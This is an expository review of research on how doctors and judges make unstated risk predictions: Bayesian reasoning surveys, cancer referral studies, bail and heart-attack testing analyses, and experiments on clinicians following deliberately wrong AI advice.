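The breast cancer answers are also odd because the median estimate was 5% both before the mammogram and after a clear one. A clear result should have divided the odds of cancer by at least four, so practitioners with a working estimate of the woman's risk should have lowered it. It seems more likely that many of them wrote down a small number both times because there was a question to answer.

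Morgan and colleagues also included a question that required no medical knowledge. A disease affects 1 person in 1,000, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If 1,000 people take the test, the one who has the disease will test positive, and so will about 50 who don't. A positive result therefore means a 1 in 51 chance of disease, or about 2%, but the median answer was 95%.

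One participant said that estimating the probability of disease "isn't how you do medicine." The researchers connect this remark with an earlier study of diagnosis, in which practitioners began by recognising patterns and only 10% went on to reason about probabilities.

Later surveys have found similar errors. Ataç, Küçükali and colleagues (2024), in *Family physicians overestimate diagnosis probabilities regardless of the test results*, interviewed 414 family doctors in Istanbul about six conditions, and the median estimates were too high for all six. The doctors put the risk of cervical cancer before screening at 5%, when the evidence suggested 0.01%. Their median answer to the question about the imaginary disease was again 95%.

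Some of the "correct" answers in this survey are doubtful, though. For a patient who probably had about an even chance of COVID-19 before a negative swab, the researchers put the risk after the swab at 0.04%. That would be right only if the test missed fewer than one infection in a thousand, and real swab tests miss far more.

Hospital staff came much closer in *Healthcare providers consistently overestimate the diagnostic probability of ventilator-associated pneumonia*, a survey of 133 clinicians about a lung infection patients can catch while on a breathing machine. They estimated the baseline risk at 20%, when it was actually 16%.

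Doctors also seem to do better when they can choose between lines of reasoning than when they have to produce a number. In *Musculoskeletal surgeons use mixed reasoning rather than pure Bayesian strategies*, Parisien, Drost and colleagues (2026) gave surgeons eight scenarios, each with four possible answers that ranged from ignoring the prior probability to updating it properly. The surgeons chose the fully Bayesian answer 29% of the time and the completely non-Bayesian one 8.6% of the time. Most answers fell in between, and a surgeon's reasoning in one scenario was a poor predictor of their reasoning in the next.

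In one scenario, a scan suggested a broken wrist bone although a break was unlikely to begin with, and only 11% of the surgeons gave proper weight to the low starting probability. Parisien and colleagues suspect that surgeons simply neglected the base rate there, but think some of the other mixed answers may reflect skill in adapting to the situation. They also warn that the wording may have revealed which answers were Bayesian, and that their mostly academic volunteers probably use Bayesian reasoning more than other surgeons do.

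Like the people in the grades experiments, the doctors in these surveys could predict badly and still know that they were predicting.

### Risk and referral among 200 family doctors

If doctors' decisions depend on a risk estimate, the two should change together. In *Determinants of physicians' referrals for suspected cancer given a risk-prediction algorithm*, Kostopoulou, Pálfi and colleagues (2025) tested this on decisions much like the one about the man with the changed bowel habit. They gave 200 GPs in England nine written cases of possible bowel cancer. According to QCancer, a published risk calculator, three of the patients had a risk of 1% to 2%, three had 5% to 9%, and three had 21% to 40%.

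For each patient, the GP first said how likely she was to make an urgent referral, on a five-point scale from "highly unlikely" to "highly likely". She then rated the risk of cancer as negligible, low, medium or high. Next she saw the case again with her two answers and QCancer's estimate, and could change either answer. QCancer gave her a probability but did not recommend an action.

The researchers expected GPs to assess the risk before deciding whether to refer, but they asked about it after the referral decision so that the question would not affect the referral. This was a good way to study a decision that rests on an unstated prediction, though probably not a perfect one, because every GP knew after three practice cases that the risk question was coming.

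The two answers were closely related. When a GP rated the risk one level higher, her answer about referral was, on average, 0.80 of a step higher. This fits the idea that referral depends on perceived risk, but a GP who had just said she would refer a patient might also have rated his risk as "high" to be consistent.

What happened after the GPs saw QCancer's estimate is more useful evidence, because it gave them new information about risk and nothing else. On average, they lowered their risk ratings by 0.14 of a level and their referral answers by 0.06 of a step. Each GP answered both questions for nine patients, making 1,800 answers of each kind:

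| | Unchanged | Lower | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of cancer | 1,176 (65%) | 429 | 195 |
| Likelihood of referral | 1,356 (75%) | 268 | 176 |

GPs changed their referral answers less often than their risk ratings, but they may still have taken their revised ratings into account. A change in risk should alter a decision only if it crosses the decision threshold. A GP who lowers a patient's estimated risk from 40% to 20% should still refer the patient.

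QCancer's estimates also raised the share of GPs' decisions that matched NICE's 3% threshold, from 68.7% to 74.7%. Most of the gain came from GPs who had been uncertain and then decided, usually against referral. When a GP was definite both before and after seeing the estimate, the share rose only from 84.6% to 86.5%, which could have been chance.

Factors other than risk also mattered. In two earlier studies by Kostopoulou's group, about a year apart, GPs who were more inclined to refer patients for one type of cancer were also more inclined to refer them for another. But GPs who were better at telling which patients needed referral in one study were not better at it in the other. To find out why some GPs were more inclined to refer, the researchers asked the 200 GPs, after the last case, about their values.

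At each level of risk, GPs rated the benefits and harms of referral for the patient, the health service or society, and themselves or their practice. The benefit to the patient was the best predictor of referral. A rating one level higher was associated with a referral answer 0.30 of a step higher, compared with 0.18 for benefits to the health service or society. Greater harm to the health service or society lowered the answer by 0.14. Consequences for the GPs or their practice had no detectable effect.

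Part of the apparent effect of values was due to risk, because GPs saw more benefit in referring patients at higher risk. Adjusting for each GP's own risk rating halved the effect of patient benefit to 0.15. GPs who thought that missing a cancer was much worse than referring someone needlessly were also more likely to refer. Seeing the algorithm's estimate did not significantly weaken the influence of any of these values.

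The researchers also asked how many patients without cancer a GP would be willing to refer in order to find one with it. The median answer was 33, almost exactly the ratio NICE's threshold implies. Yet GPs' answers did not significantly predict whether they referred the patients in the cases, although the data were too weak to rule out a link. GPs might know the official trade-off but not use it, or they might not think in such numbers at all.

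Kostopoulou and colleagues favour the second explanation. They draw on fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people store both the rough meaning of information ("this risk is high") and the exact details ("15%"), but decide mostly by the rough meaning. People then apply an equally rough value, such as "better safe than sorry". On this account, a GP does make a prediction and can report it, but as a category rather than a percentage. That would help explain why doctors can refer patients fairly sensibly and still give wildly inaccurate estimates in surveys that require a number.

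### Skill without probabilities

Some psychologists doubt that experts need to think about probability at all. In the 1980s Gary Klein and colleagues asked fire commanders how they had made decisions at real fires. As Klein reports in *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground*, the commanders compared two or more options in fewer than 12% of cases. In over 80% they recognised the situation as typical and took the usual action for it. Klein called this recognition-primed decision making.

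Tikhomirov, Semmler and colleagues made a similar argument about medicine in *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2024. With experience, a clinician learns which cues matter and can take in the essentials of a case quickly and accurately. In Koch's (2024) *Bridging the chasm between AI technology and clinicians*, Tikhomirov gives the example of a bright nodule on a mammogram, which could point to a particular type of tumour. The symptoms on the request form could also affect how readily a radiologist spots something on the image.

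According to *Clinical Cognition in the Context of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of a paper by Tikhomirov and colleagues, such methods work as well as more complex ones because they exploit the setting the clinician works in. Psychologists call this ecological rationality. If the paper is right, asking doctors for probabilities tests them on something they don't do, and their poor answers are weak evidence of how well they treat patients.

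The 200 GPs' answers offer some support for this view. Before they saw any algorithm, about 85% of their definite answers were correct by NICE's threshold. But a third of the patients had a risk above 20%, which made those decisions easy, and the GPs may have been following referral guidelines rather than their own sense of the case. Skilled recognition also depends on reliable cues and on finding out when one was wrong. A GP who sends a patient home may never hear that another doctor found the patient's cancer a year later.

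Even if recognition works well, it still seems to involve prediction. Tissington (2004), in *Command decisions*, lists four things that come with recognising a situation in Klein's model: the cues that matter, plausible goals, typical actions, and expectancies, which are beliefs about what will happen next. According to ShadowBox Training's *A Primer on Recognition Primed Decision-Making (RPD)* (2025), a commander looks again at the situation if events don't match what he expects. Before acting, he may also imagine how his plan is likely to turn out. So Klein's commanders made forecasts even though they didn't compare options.

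The same applies to a doctor who recognises a child's rash as a sign of a harmless virus. If the child is much worse the next morning, the doctor will be surprised, because she expected the illness to stay mild. That expectation was a prediction, even if she never thought "95% likely to be harmless".

This argument has limits. A doctor who refers every patient with a certain symptom because she is following a guideline may have no expectation about the patient in front of her. The people who wrote the guideline made the prediction, and she may only be carrying out their decision.

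Diagnosing by recognising a pattern makes a prediction easy to miss. *Transforming clinical reasoning*, a 2026 review, describes pattern recognition as largely automatic and unconscious, and adds that ideas about treatment come to mind immediately, probably also without conscious thought. A doctor who sees a rash and at once thinks "virus, send home" may feel that she saw the diagnosis and did the usual thing, without noticing that she made a prediction.

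To notice her prediction, a doctor has to realise that she is relying on something she doesn't know, and have some idea of what would show that she was wrong. She doesn't have to give the prediction a number. A doctor who tells the parents to come back if the rash stops fading under pressure may have done both, unless she says it to everyone out of habit. Morgan's participant who said that probability "isn't how you do medicine" might easily meet both conditions. Another participant could write "5%" on the form and still think a clear mammogram means that the woman has no cancer.

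## How can an unstated prediction be recovered from someone's choices?

Asking a doctor for a probability may lead her to form one she did not have before. Some economists have instead collected thousands of people's past decisions and worked out what those people would have had to believe for the decisions to make sense. This works only for decisions that depend on a prediction.

### Umbrellas and rain dances

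*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) compares two people thinking about rain. One sees clouds and wonders whether to take an umbrella to work. This person only needs to know how likely rain is, because carrying an umbrella won't change the weather. The other faces a drought and wonders whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dancing causes rain.

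Suppose π is how good the result is, X₀ is the action and Y is the unknown outcome, here rain. The effect of the action on the result has two parts:

dπ/dX₀ = ∂π/∂X₀ + (∂π/∂Y) × (∂Y/∂X₀)

The term ∂π/∂X₀ is what the action is worth in itself. An umbrella is worth a lot in a downpour and nothing in sunshine, so we have to predict Y to work this term out. The rest of the formula is the value of any change the action makes to Y, and to work that out we need to know how the action affects Y. Only the prediction matters when deciding whether to take an umbrella, because an umbrella has no effect on rain, whereas a rain dance is worth nothing in itself and would be useful only if it caused rain. Kleinberg and colleagues call decisions like the umbrella one "prediction policy problems" and argue that economists have neglected them.

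Their main example is replacing a worn hip or knee. The operation is painful and recovery takes months, so it is worthwhile only if the patient lives long enough to benefit. A surgeon who operates is relying on a prediction that the patient will live that long, whether or not she thinks about it. In a sample from Medicare, the American public insurance scheme for older people, 98,090 patients had such an operation in 2010, and 4.2% of them died between one and twelve months later. The researchers left out deaths in the first month because the surgery might have caused them. An algorithm then ranked patients by their risk of dying, using only insurance claims from before the operation. Of the riskiest tenth, 24% died between one and twelve months after surgery.

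Some of those operations may have been reasonable. A patient with a broken hip may need surgery even if he is unlikely to live long, and the claims data did not reliably distinguish such cases. But the riskiest patients did not seem to have more to gain from surgery, judging by how often they had seen a doctor or received injections for joint pain.

### Choices that no threshold can explain

Choices can reveal a mistaken prediction. Suppose a doctor tests all 1,000 patients in group A and finds that 10 of them (1%) have the disease. She tests none of the 1,000 patients in group B, and 60 of them (6%) later turn out to have had it. If a missed case is equally bad in both groups, and a needless test is too, then the same level of risk should justify a test in either group.

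If she tests only people whose risk she puts above her threshold, she must have thought that group A was at higher risk than group B. Group A's risk was actually a sixth of group B's. We can't tell which group she was wrong about without knowing her threshold. If it was 3%, she was wrong about both. If it was 0.5%, she was right to test group A but wrong about group B. If it was 10%, she was right not to test group B but wrong about group A. No threshold makes both choices right. By testing group B instead of group A, she could have found 60 cases instead of 10 with the same number of tests.

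We would have learned much less if she had tested both groups. She might have overestimated the risk in group A, or she might have been so worried about missing a case that a 1% risk was enough for her to test. Her actual choice reveals her mistaken prediction because she ranked the groups' risks in the wrong order.

She can still defend her choices if she weighs the benefits and harms of testing differently in the two groups. Perhaps the patients in group B are frail and would gain little from treatment. By the threshold formula, testing at a risk of 1% makes sense if the benefit of testing someone with the disease is at least 99 times the harm of a needless test. Not testing at 6% makes sense if the benefit is less than about 16 times the harm. The ratio of benefit to harm would have to be more than six times as high in group A as in group B. That is believable if group B is very frail,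 but not if the groups differ only in, say, how long ago they last had a blood test.

The example also assumes that we know how many people in group B had the disease. Real records often lack this information, because an untested patient may never be diagnosed, and we can't observe whether a jailed defendant would have missed his court date if released. Researchers call this the selective labels problem.

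Missing outcomes matter more when the doctor knows things that the researcher doesn't. Suppose she tests only half of each group, choosing the patients who look grey and sweaty. The untested patients are then probably healthier than their records suggest, and a researcher who assumed that they had the same risk as the tested patients would wrongly conclude that she had missed cases. But if we know everyone's outcome, her extra information can't justify her choices in the original example. Accurate estimates would average 1% in group A and 6% in group B. For all of group A to be above her threshold and all of group B below it, the threshold would have to be both below 1% and above 6%, which is impossible.

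### Bail decisions in New York

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial has to predict what the defendant will do. New York City asks its judges to consider only whether the defendant will fail to appear in court. In a 2018 paper, Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and two colleagues compared the judges' choices with an algorithm's, using data on arrests between November 2008 and November 2013. *Empirical Analysis of Prediction Mistakes in New York City Pretrial Data* (Rambachan and Ludwig, 2024), a later reanalysis of the data, reports that 758,027 of these cases involved a decision about release.

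An algorithm that ranks defendants by risk will sometimes release someone the judge jailed, and nobody knows what that person would have done if released. The 2018 study dealt with this partly by using differences between judges. New York's judges work shifts by rota, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants. Researchers can therefore start with the defendants lenient judges released, whose behaviour is on record, and have the algorithm choose which of them to jail until it has jailed as many as a strict judge would. They can then compare its results with the strict judge's without guessing how anyone in jail would have behaved.

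In one simulation, the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It would have reduced racial disparities at the same time. Gains this large would not have been possible if judges had ranked defendants accurately by risk.

However, the algorithm and the judges may have had different aims. A judge might release a young man she considers risky because she thinks jail would harm him more than it would a 40-year-old. Her choice reflects how she weighs those harms, but the algorithm's standard would count it as a bad prediction. In *Identifying Prediction Mistakes in Observational Data*, Rambachan (2021) points out that the 2018 study combined the choices of all the judges. Concluding from this that judges predict badly requires assuming that they all had the same valuations, that these did not vary with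 the defendant, and that no judge had better private information than another.

### Testing for heart attacks

Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2019), in *Diagnosing Physician Error*, found groups like A and B in a real emergency department. They studied heart attacks caused by a new blockage in the arteries that supply the heart. To look for such a blockage, doctors can give the patient a stress test, often on a treadmill, or thread an instrument into the arteries and inject dye. Both tests are expensive, and the second can cause a stroke or kidney failure.

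The researchers had records of 246,265 visits to a highly ranked American hospital between 2010 and 2015. Doctors tested for a blockage in 2.9% of visits. In 14.6% of those cases the patient then had a stent (a tube that holds the artery open) or bypass surgery, which the researchers took as a sign that the test had found something. They trained an algorithm on part of the data to predict this result from what the hospital knew when the patient arrived, and used it to sort the remaining patients by risk. They judged whether doctors had been wrong about a group by what had happened to the patients in it, rather than by the algorithm's prediction.

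Doctors tested many people who had little to gain. For the lowest-risk fifth of tested patients, testing cost about $1.35 million for each year of life it saved. Overall, 62% of tests exceeded $150,000 per year of life saved, a common limit for worthwhile care. Being paid for each test could explain why doctors tested people at very low risk. It would not explain why they tested only 38% of patients in the highest-risk group, since they would have at least as much financial reason to test them.

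The doctors had information about the untested patients that the algorithm lacked. If its predictions were right, testing the high-risk patients whom doctors had left untested would have produced 2,738 positive results, about ten times as many as the doctors got. Mullainathan and Obermeyer considered this implausible. One thing missing from the algorithm's data was the ECG, a recording of the heart's electrical activity. When they added ECGs for the patients who had them, the predicted risk fell for 97.5% of patients, including all of the highest-risk untested ones. Anyone who trusted the original algorithm would have greatly overestimated the doctors' mistakes.

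The researchers counted deaths and serious heart problems in the 30 days after each visit. Under doctors' own decision rules, a test is worth considering when the risk of such an event is above 2%. The rate was 1.1% among all eligible untested patients, but 15.6% and 6.8% in the two groups that the algorithm rated riskiest. Doctors seem to have underestimated the risk to these two groups, which made up less than 1% of the untested patients.

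ECG records can help show whether the doctors missed the danger or recognised it but judged these patients too frail for treatment, which would be a valuation. A doctor who suspects a heart attack at all will order an ECG, even for a patient who could never have surgery, because the test is cheap and harmless and helps her choose drugs. In a slightly broader high-risk group, 19% of patients had neither an ECG nor a test for blockage, and 4.3% of those patients died or had a serious heart problem within a month.

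The researchers also used chance differences between shifts. Some teams tested more than others, and which team a patient saw depended on when he arrived. Compared with high-risk patients who arrived during the shifts that tested least, they estimated that those who arrived during the shifts that tested most were about a third less likely to die within a year. Patients on average did no better on those shifts. This is the most direct evidence that the doctors were leaving the wrong people untested, though it holds only if the teams that tested more did not also help high-risk patients in some other way.

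Those shifts also show why it matters whether the fault lies in the threshold or in the prediction. The shifts with the lowest testing rates tested 0.4% of the lowest-risk patients, compared with 3.0% on the shifts with the highest rates, but they tested only 5.8% of the highest-risk patients, compared with 32.3%. Pressure to test less would reduce waste but also leave more heart attacks undiagnosed.

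The doctors' choices give some clues about how they predicted. The version of the algorithm that best matched whom they tested used 49 variables, while the version that best predicted the test results needed 224. Doctors also gave too much weight to chest pain. Among patients with the same predicted risk, they were 16 percentage points more likely to test those who complained of it. Chest pain is the textbook symptom, so they may have judged partly by how much a patient resembled a typical case, as people did when they guessed Tom W.'s field of study. Mullainathan and Obermeyer call this evidence suggestive. They found both kinds of testing error again in 4.4 million emergency visits by Medicare patients, although those records had no ECGs.

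### What a researcher has to assume

Rambachan worked out what has to be true before anyone can call a choice a prediction mistake, and the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* published his final version in 2024. For bail, the argument goes like this:

1. The researcher decides which recorded facts about a defendant may affect the judge's valuation. His age might, for example, if she is more reluctant to jail young people. Other facts, such as whether he has missed court before, may affect only her estimate of his risk.
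2. The researcher lets the judge weigh needless detention against a missed court date however she likes, and lets this vary with the facts that may affect valuation. She may also have any amount of private information, such as how he behaved in the courtroom.
3. The researcher works out the largest share of jailed defendants who could have failed to appear if the judge had released them.
4. Among defendants who are alike in every fact that may affect valuation, the researcher compares those the judge released with those she jailed. If her estimates are accurate, no group she released should have a higher failure rate than the highest possible rate for any group she jailed.
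5. If one does, no valuation of the permitted kind and no private information can make her choices consistent with accurate estimates. Rambachan calls this a systematic prediction mistake.

The test could not rule anything out without a restriction on valuations, because a judge could have a different threshold for every type of defendant. It also needs a limit on the missing outcomes, because otherwise she might have known for certain that everyone she jailed would have run away.

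In New York, judges are assigned to cases almost at random, which provides that limit. Suppose that lenient judges release 95 out of 100 defendants of a certain type, and 10 of the 95 fail to appear. Even if the other five would all have failed to appear, that makes at most 15 in 100. A stricter judge sees 100 similar defendants and releases 70, of whom 7 fail to appear. So at most 8 of the 30 she jailed, or 27%, would have failed to appear. If she also released defendants of another type, of the same age and facing similar charges, and 40% of them failed to appear, then she ranked the two types' risk in the wrong order. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Bail Decisions*, also used near-random assignment to estimate the average risk of misconduct among Black and white defendants.

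Rambachan applied his test separately to the 25 judges who had heard the most cases, each of whom had decided at least 5,000. The records allowed so many combinations of characteristics that there were only about four cases of each, so he used an algorithm to sort defendants into ten levels of risk. The algorithm was not especially accurate. Given one released defendant who failed to appear and one who came to court, it would rate the first as riskier about 69% of the time. However, the test itself uses the defendants' actual behaviour, so poor sorting mostly makes the judges' mistakes harder to find.

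At least five of the 25 judges (20%) failed the test when their valuations could depend on the defendant's race and age, and at least eight (32%) failed when their valuations could depend on race and whether the charge was a felony. These figures allow for some judges failing by chance when a researcher tests so many. They are minimums, so the judges who passed did not necessarily predict well.

The result also depends on what the researcher thinks judges are trying to predict. When Rambachan and Ludwig counted a new arrest as well as a missed court date, at least 64% of the judges failed. When they let judges weigh missed court dates, violent crime and other crime separately, at least 20% failed again, as in the earlier result.

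The judges who failed reacted too little to differences in risk. If one group of defendants had an 80% chance of failing to appear and another had a 20% chance, such a judge might act as though the chances were 67% and 33%. The worst mistakes all involved defendants at very high or very low risk. By contrast, Kahneman and Tversky found that people's predictions of grades were too extreme for the evidence. The same judge could make both errors if she pays too little attention to a defendant's record and too much to how he seems in court, but the data can't show this.

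Rambachan also found signs that these judges had useful information that was not in the records. Letting an algorithm decide only the cases at the extremes of risk did at least as well as the judges, however heavily he weighted needless detention, but letting it decide every case did worse than the judges for some weightings. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) examine whether people who override an algorithm are adding such information or making mistakes.

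The hardest problem for Rambachan's test remains that a judge may care about something the records leave out. Rambachan and Ludwig give family circumstances as an example. Suppose a mother of small children is more likely than others to miss court, because she can't always find childcare, and the judge is also more reluctant to jail her. The judge may predict the risk accurately and release her anyway. If enough cases are like this, the judge will fail the test without having made a prediction mistake. The findings are also about decisions made before 2019, when New York changed its bail rules.

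### Whether the person knew she was predicting

Rambachan says only that these judges act "as-if" their beliefs about risk were mistaken, and takes no position on what they were thinking. One judge might have thought "he'll probably turn up" and been wrong. Another might have thought only "this is a minor charge, so he can go home", without considering whether the defendant would come back. If they made the same choices, they would get the same result on the test. A judge who passes may not have noticed her predictions either, since a good habit can produce accurate choices without her thinking about risk.

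Mullainathan and Obermeyer assume in their model that doctors are unaware of their errors and believe their predictions are correct, but they did not measure this.

The strongest evidence that doctors overlooked something comes from the patients who never had an ECG. Mullainathan and Obermeyer write that doctors "simply seem to overlook the risk for these patients". A doctor may have taken a patient's nausea for a stomach bug and never thought about his heart. Or she may have thought about it and wrongly decided that a man of his age with no chest pain was very unlikely to be having a heart attack. Either way, she would have sent him home without an ECG, and the hospital's records would look the same.

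## What do people do when an AI's prediction is wrong?

Experiments can show how a doctor would have acted on different advice, which hospital records can't. Researchers who already know the right answers can make some of an AI's output wrong, show it to doctors, and count how often they follow the wrong advice.

In some experiments, participants give a number, such as the percentage of cells in a sample that are cancerous. In others, they choose a category, such as "probably benign", which is a coarser prediction. When participants choose an action instead, the results are harder to interpret, because the right action also depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be.

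### Wrong suggestions about mammograms

Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast scan looks. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, explains that the radiologists thought they were using a new AI product, but its suggestions were simulated. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong.

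That drop of 60 percentage points probably overstates the harm from wrong advice. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* gives 80% as the radiologists' accuracy with correct advice, not their accuracy when reading alone. If they would have got 60% right alone, correct advice would have raised their accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice would have lowered it by 40. We can't split the real drop this way without knowing their unaided accuracy.

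Filippo Pesapane and colleagues at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan did include unaided reading. Six radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: once alone, once with an AI's suggested category, and once with the category and a heatmap of the areas the AI had relied on. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the researchers secretly moved 30% of the AI's categories by one step so that the mistakes would be plausible rather than obvious.

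When radiologists saw an altered category before making their own decision, they followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). When they saw it afterwards, they changed a correct answer towards the wrong one in 61 of 180 cases (34%). The second result is better evidence that the AI caused the mistakes, because a radiologist who saw the category first might have chosen it anyway. Both rates were about half as high with the heatmap. However, the study had only six radiologists, and the AI was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate.

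An AI can also mislead people by failing to flag something. Sánchez describes a study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without an AI's prompts. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The additional misses were omission errors, like those in Skitka's flight simulator.

### Estimating a percentage

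In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 tissue images. At least two weeks later, the experts repeated the estimates with an AI's help. The AI was a real system that made its own mistakes. It was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

Direct DNA sequencing needs a sample with at least 25% tumour cells, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%. Experts made 560 estimates with the AI. In 38 of these (7%), the expert had been right alone but changed to a wrong estimate after the AI gave wrong advice. In another 29, the expert changed from wrong to right after correct advice.

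The 7% is a share of all the estimates, including those where the AI was right, so it looks low beside the mammography results. To find how often experts followed wrong advice, we would have to divide the 38 by the number of times an expert who had been right saw wrong advice. For example, if the AI was on the wrong side of 25% for four of the 20 images, it gave wrong advice 112 times, and 38 is about a third of that.

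Some of the 38 may also have had nothing to do with the AI. Someone who says 27% one day may well say 23% two weeks later. No group repeated the task without the AI, so we don't know how often that happened.

In a statistical model of the experts' final percentages, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so they roughly averaged the two. Ignoring the model's constant, an expert who first said 20% and then saw the AI's 40% would end up at about 29% (0.55 × 20 + 0.44 × 40 = 28.6). She would have crossed the 25% line without accepting the AI's answer.

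Splitting the difference between their own estimate and the AI's reduced the experts' mean error from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points when they could take their time, and from 15.3 to 12.2 when they had ten seconds per image. But they also moved towards the AI's estimate when it was worse than their own, though not as far as when it was better. Wrong advice overturned a correct answer 19 times in 280 with the time limit and 19 times in 280 without it. The time limit did seem to make those mistakes larger, with an average error of 27.8 points instead of 19.4.

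### Choosing an action

STITCHES's *The surgeon in the loop* (2026) summarises an experiment in which Morais and colleagues showed 19 surgeons still images from robotic gallbladder operations. A mock AI had marked where to cut, and the surgeons could accept or reject each suggestion. They accepted 43 of the 71 wrong suggestions (61%).

The surgeons also accepted 77% of the correct suggestions. If they had been unable to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones, they would have accepted the same share of each, so they could tell them apart, but not well. A still image may not have given them enough information.

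The surgeons made the right choice 65.4% of the time overall. This figure and the two acceptance rates imply that about 160 suggestions were correct and about 31% were wrong. A surgeon who accepted every suggestion would have been right about 69% of the time, so on accuracy alone, the surgeons should have trusted the AI more.

But accuracy counts rejecting a good suggestion and accepting a bad one as equally bad errors. A surgeon who rejects a good suggestion can look again and choose her own line, whereas cutting in the wrong place can do lasting damage. If accepting a bad suggestion is nine times as bad as rejecting a good one, then by the threshold formula she should accept a suggestion only when she is at least 90% sure it is right. By that standard, the surgeons probably accepted far too many suggestions.

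In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists 15 written breast cases that ChatGPT had invented and two radiologists had checked. Each case came with an AI's estimate of the risk of cancer and a short interpretation. For each case, the trainees chose a BI-RADS category and then recommended a next step, such as a biopsy. In half of the 300 answers, the trainee had seen an estimate that was wrong by at least 33 percentage points.

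The trainees recommended the right next step 84% of the time when the AI's estimate was correct and 67% when it was wrong. They chose the right category 73% of the time with a correct estimate and 62% with a wrong one, a difference that could have been due to chance. With only 20 trainees, the drops of 17 and 11 percentage points are too similar to establish Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' conclusion that automation bias shows up more in actions than in categories.

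When the less experienced trainees saw a case of cancer with a correct risk estimate, they recommended the right next step 92% of the time but chose the right category only 44% of the time. So a trainee could choose the right action after stating a prediction that didn't support it. A researcher who had collected only the categories would have badly misjudged what these trainees would do for patients.

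Wrong advice can also mislead doctors when they reason about a whole case. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 physicians, all with 20 hours of training in AI, could consult a chatbot about six written cases. Physicians whose chatbot's advice included deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those whose chatbot's advice did not.

### When patients' outcomes contradict the AI

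Doctors might stop following an AI if their patients' outcomes showed them its mistakes. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 105 and 118 physicians. The physicians imagined treating an invented disease with a new drug of unproven effectiveness. An AI had labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to the drug and 30 as less sensitive. For each patient, the physician chose whether to give the drug and then saw whether the patient recovered.

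The labels were unrelated to whether patients recovered, with or without the drug. In one experiment, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it. In the other, the drug was useless, and 70% recovered either way. The physicians' main task was to choose actions, but after the last patient they also estimated how effective the drug was for each type of patient, from 0 to 100. Vinas and colleagues defined the correct answer as the difference between the two recovery rates, which was 50 for the drug that worked and 0 for the useless one.

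| | "Highly sensitive" patients | "Less sensitive" patients |
|---|---|---|
| Working drug: share treated | 89% | 56% |
| Working drug: estimated effectiveness (correct answer 50) | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: share treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: estimated effectiveness (correct answer 0) | 67.6 | 47.2 |

The labels affected what the physicians did and what they believed at the end. In the experiment where the drug worked, the average physician left about 13 of the "less sensitive" patients untreated, and treating them would have produced about seven more recoveries. Physicians in that experiment who rated the AI as less reliable still followed its labels about as much as the others did.

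The physicians' own choices made the evidence harder to interpret. With the working drug, the average physician treated 27 of the 30 "highly sensitive" patients and 17 of the "less sensitive" ones, so about 19 patients in the first group would have recovered, compared with 14 in the second. Anyone who compared those totals would have concluded that the AI was right, but the totals differed because more patients in the first group had received the drug. This difference in treatment can't explain the results for the useless drug, because about 21 of 30 patients recovered in each group.

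Vinas and colleagues had run much the same experiments in 2025 on anonymous internet users, without mentioning AI, and found the same pattern. Being a doctor apparently gave little protection, though the doctors couldn't use their medical knowledge, because the disease was invented and the label was the only information about each patient.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave people a real medical task and made the AI assisting them less accurate during the task. The 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, listened to 40 recorded heart sounds and classified each as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them the AI was 96% accurate, but it correctly classified nine of the first ten sounds, six of the next ten, five of the third ten and none of the last ten.

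Participants' accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten sounds to 58% on the last ten. Half of the participants also classified each sound before seeing the AI's answer, and the accuracy of those first answers did not fall significantly, so the sounds had not become harder. The AI was wrong on all of the last ten, so 58% accuracy means that participants still rejected its answer more often than they accepted it.

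Only six of the 48 participants mentioned afterwards that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 said so when asked directly whether the system had changed. They even had an extra clue in the last ten trials, because the picture of the sound wave on the screen came from a different recording.

### Experience with the task

Wrong advice often has less effect on experienced people doing familiar work. The table shows how often two groups were right when the AI's advice was correct and when it was wrong. The radiologists in Dratsch et al. chose a category, and the trainees in Dusunceli Atman et al. recommended a next step.

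| | Correct advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Radiologists, moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Radiologists, very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |
| Trainees, early stage | 77.3% | 45.3% |
| Trainees, advanced | 90.7% | 89.3% |

The radiologists all did about equally well when the advice was correct, so the less experienced ones' dependence on it showed only when it was wrong. Wrong advice hardly affected the advanced trainees, who seem to have recognised it. Their median confidence in the wrong risk estimates was 1 out of 5, compared with 3 among the early-stage trainees. But these estimates were far off, which someone who knows the field should easily spot. The radiologists in Milan had to notice a shift of a single category, and the gap between experience levels was smaller there. The least experienced pair followed 42% of the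 wrong categories they saw first, and the most experienced pair followed 30%.

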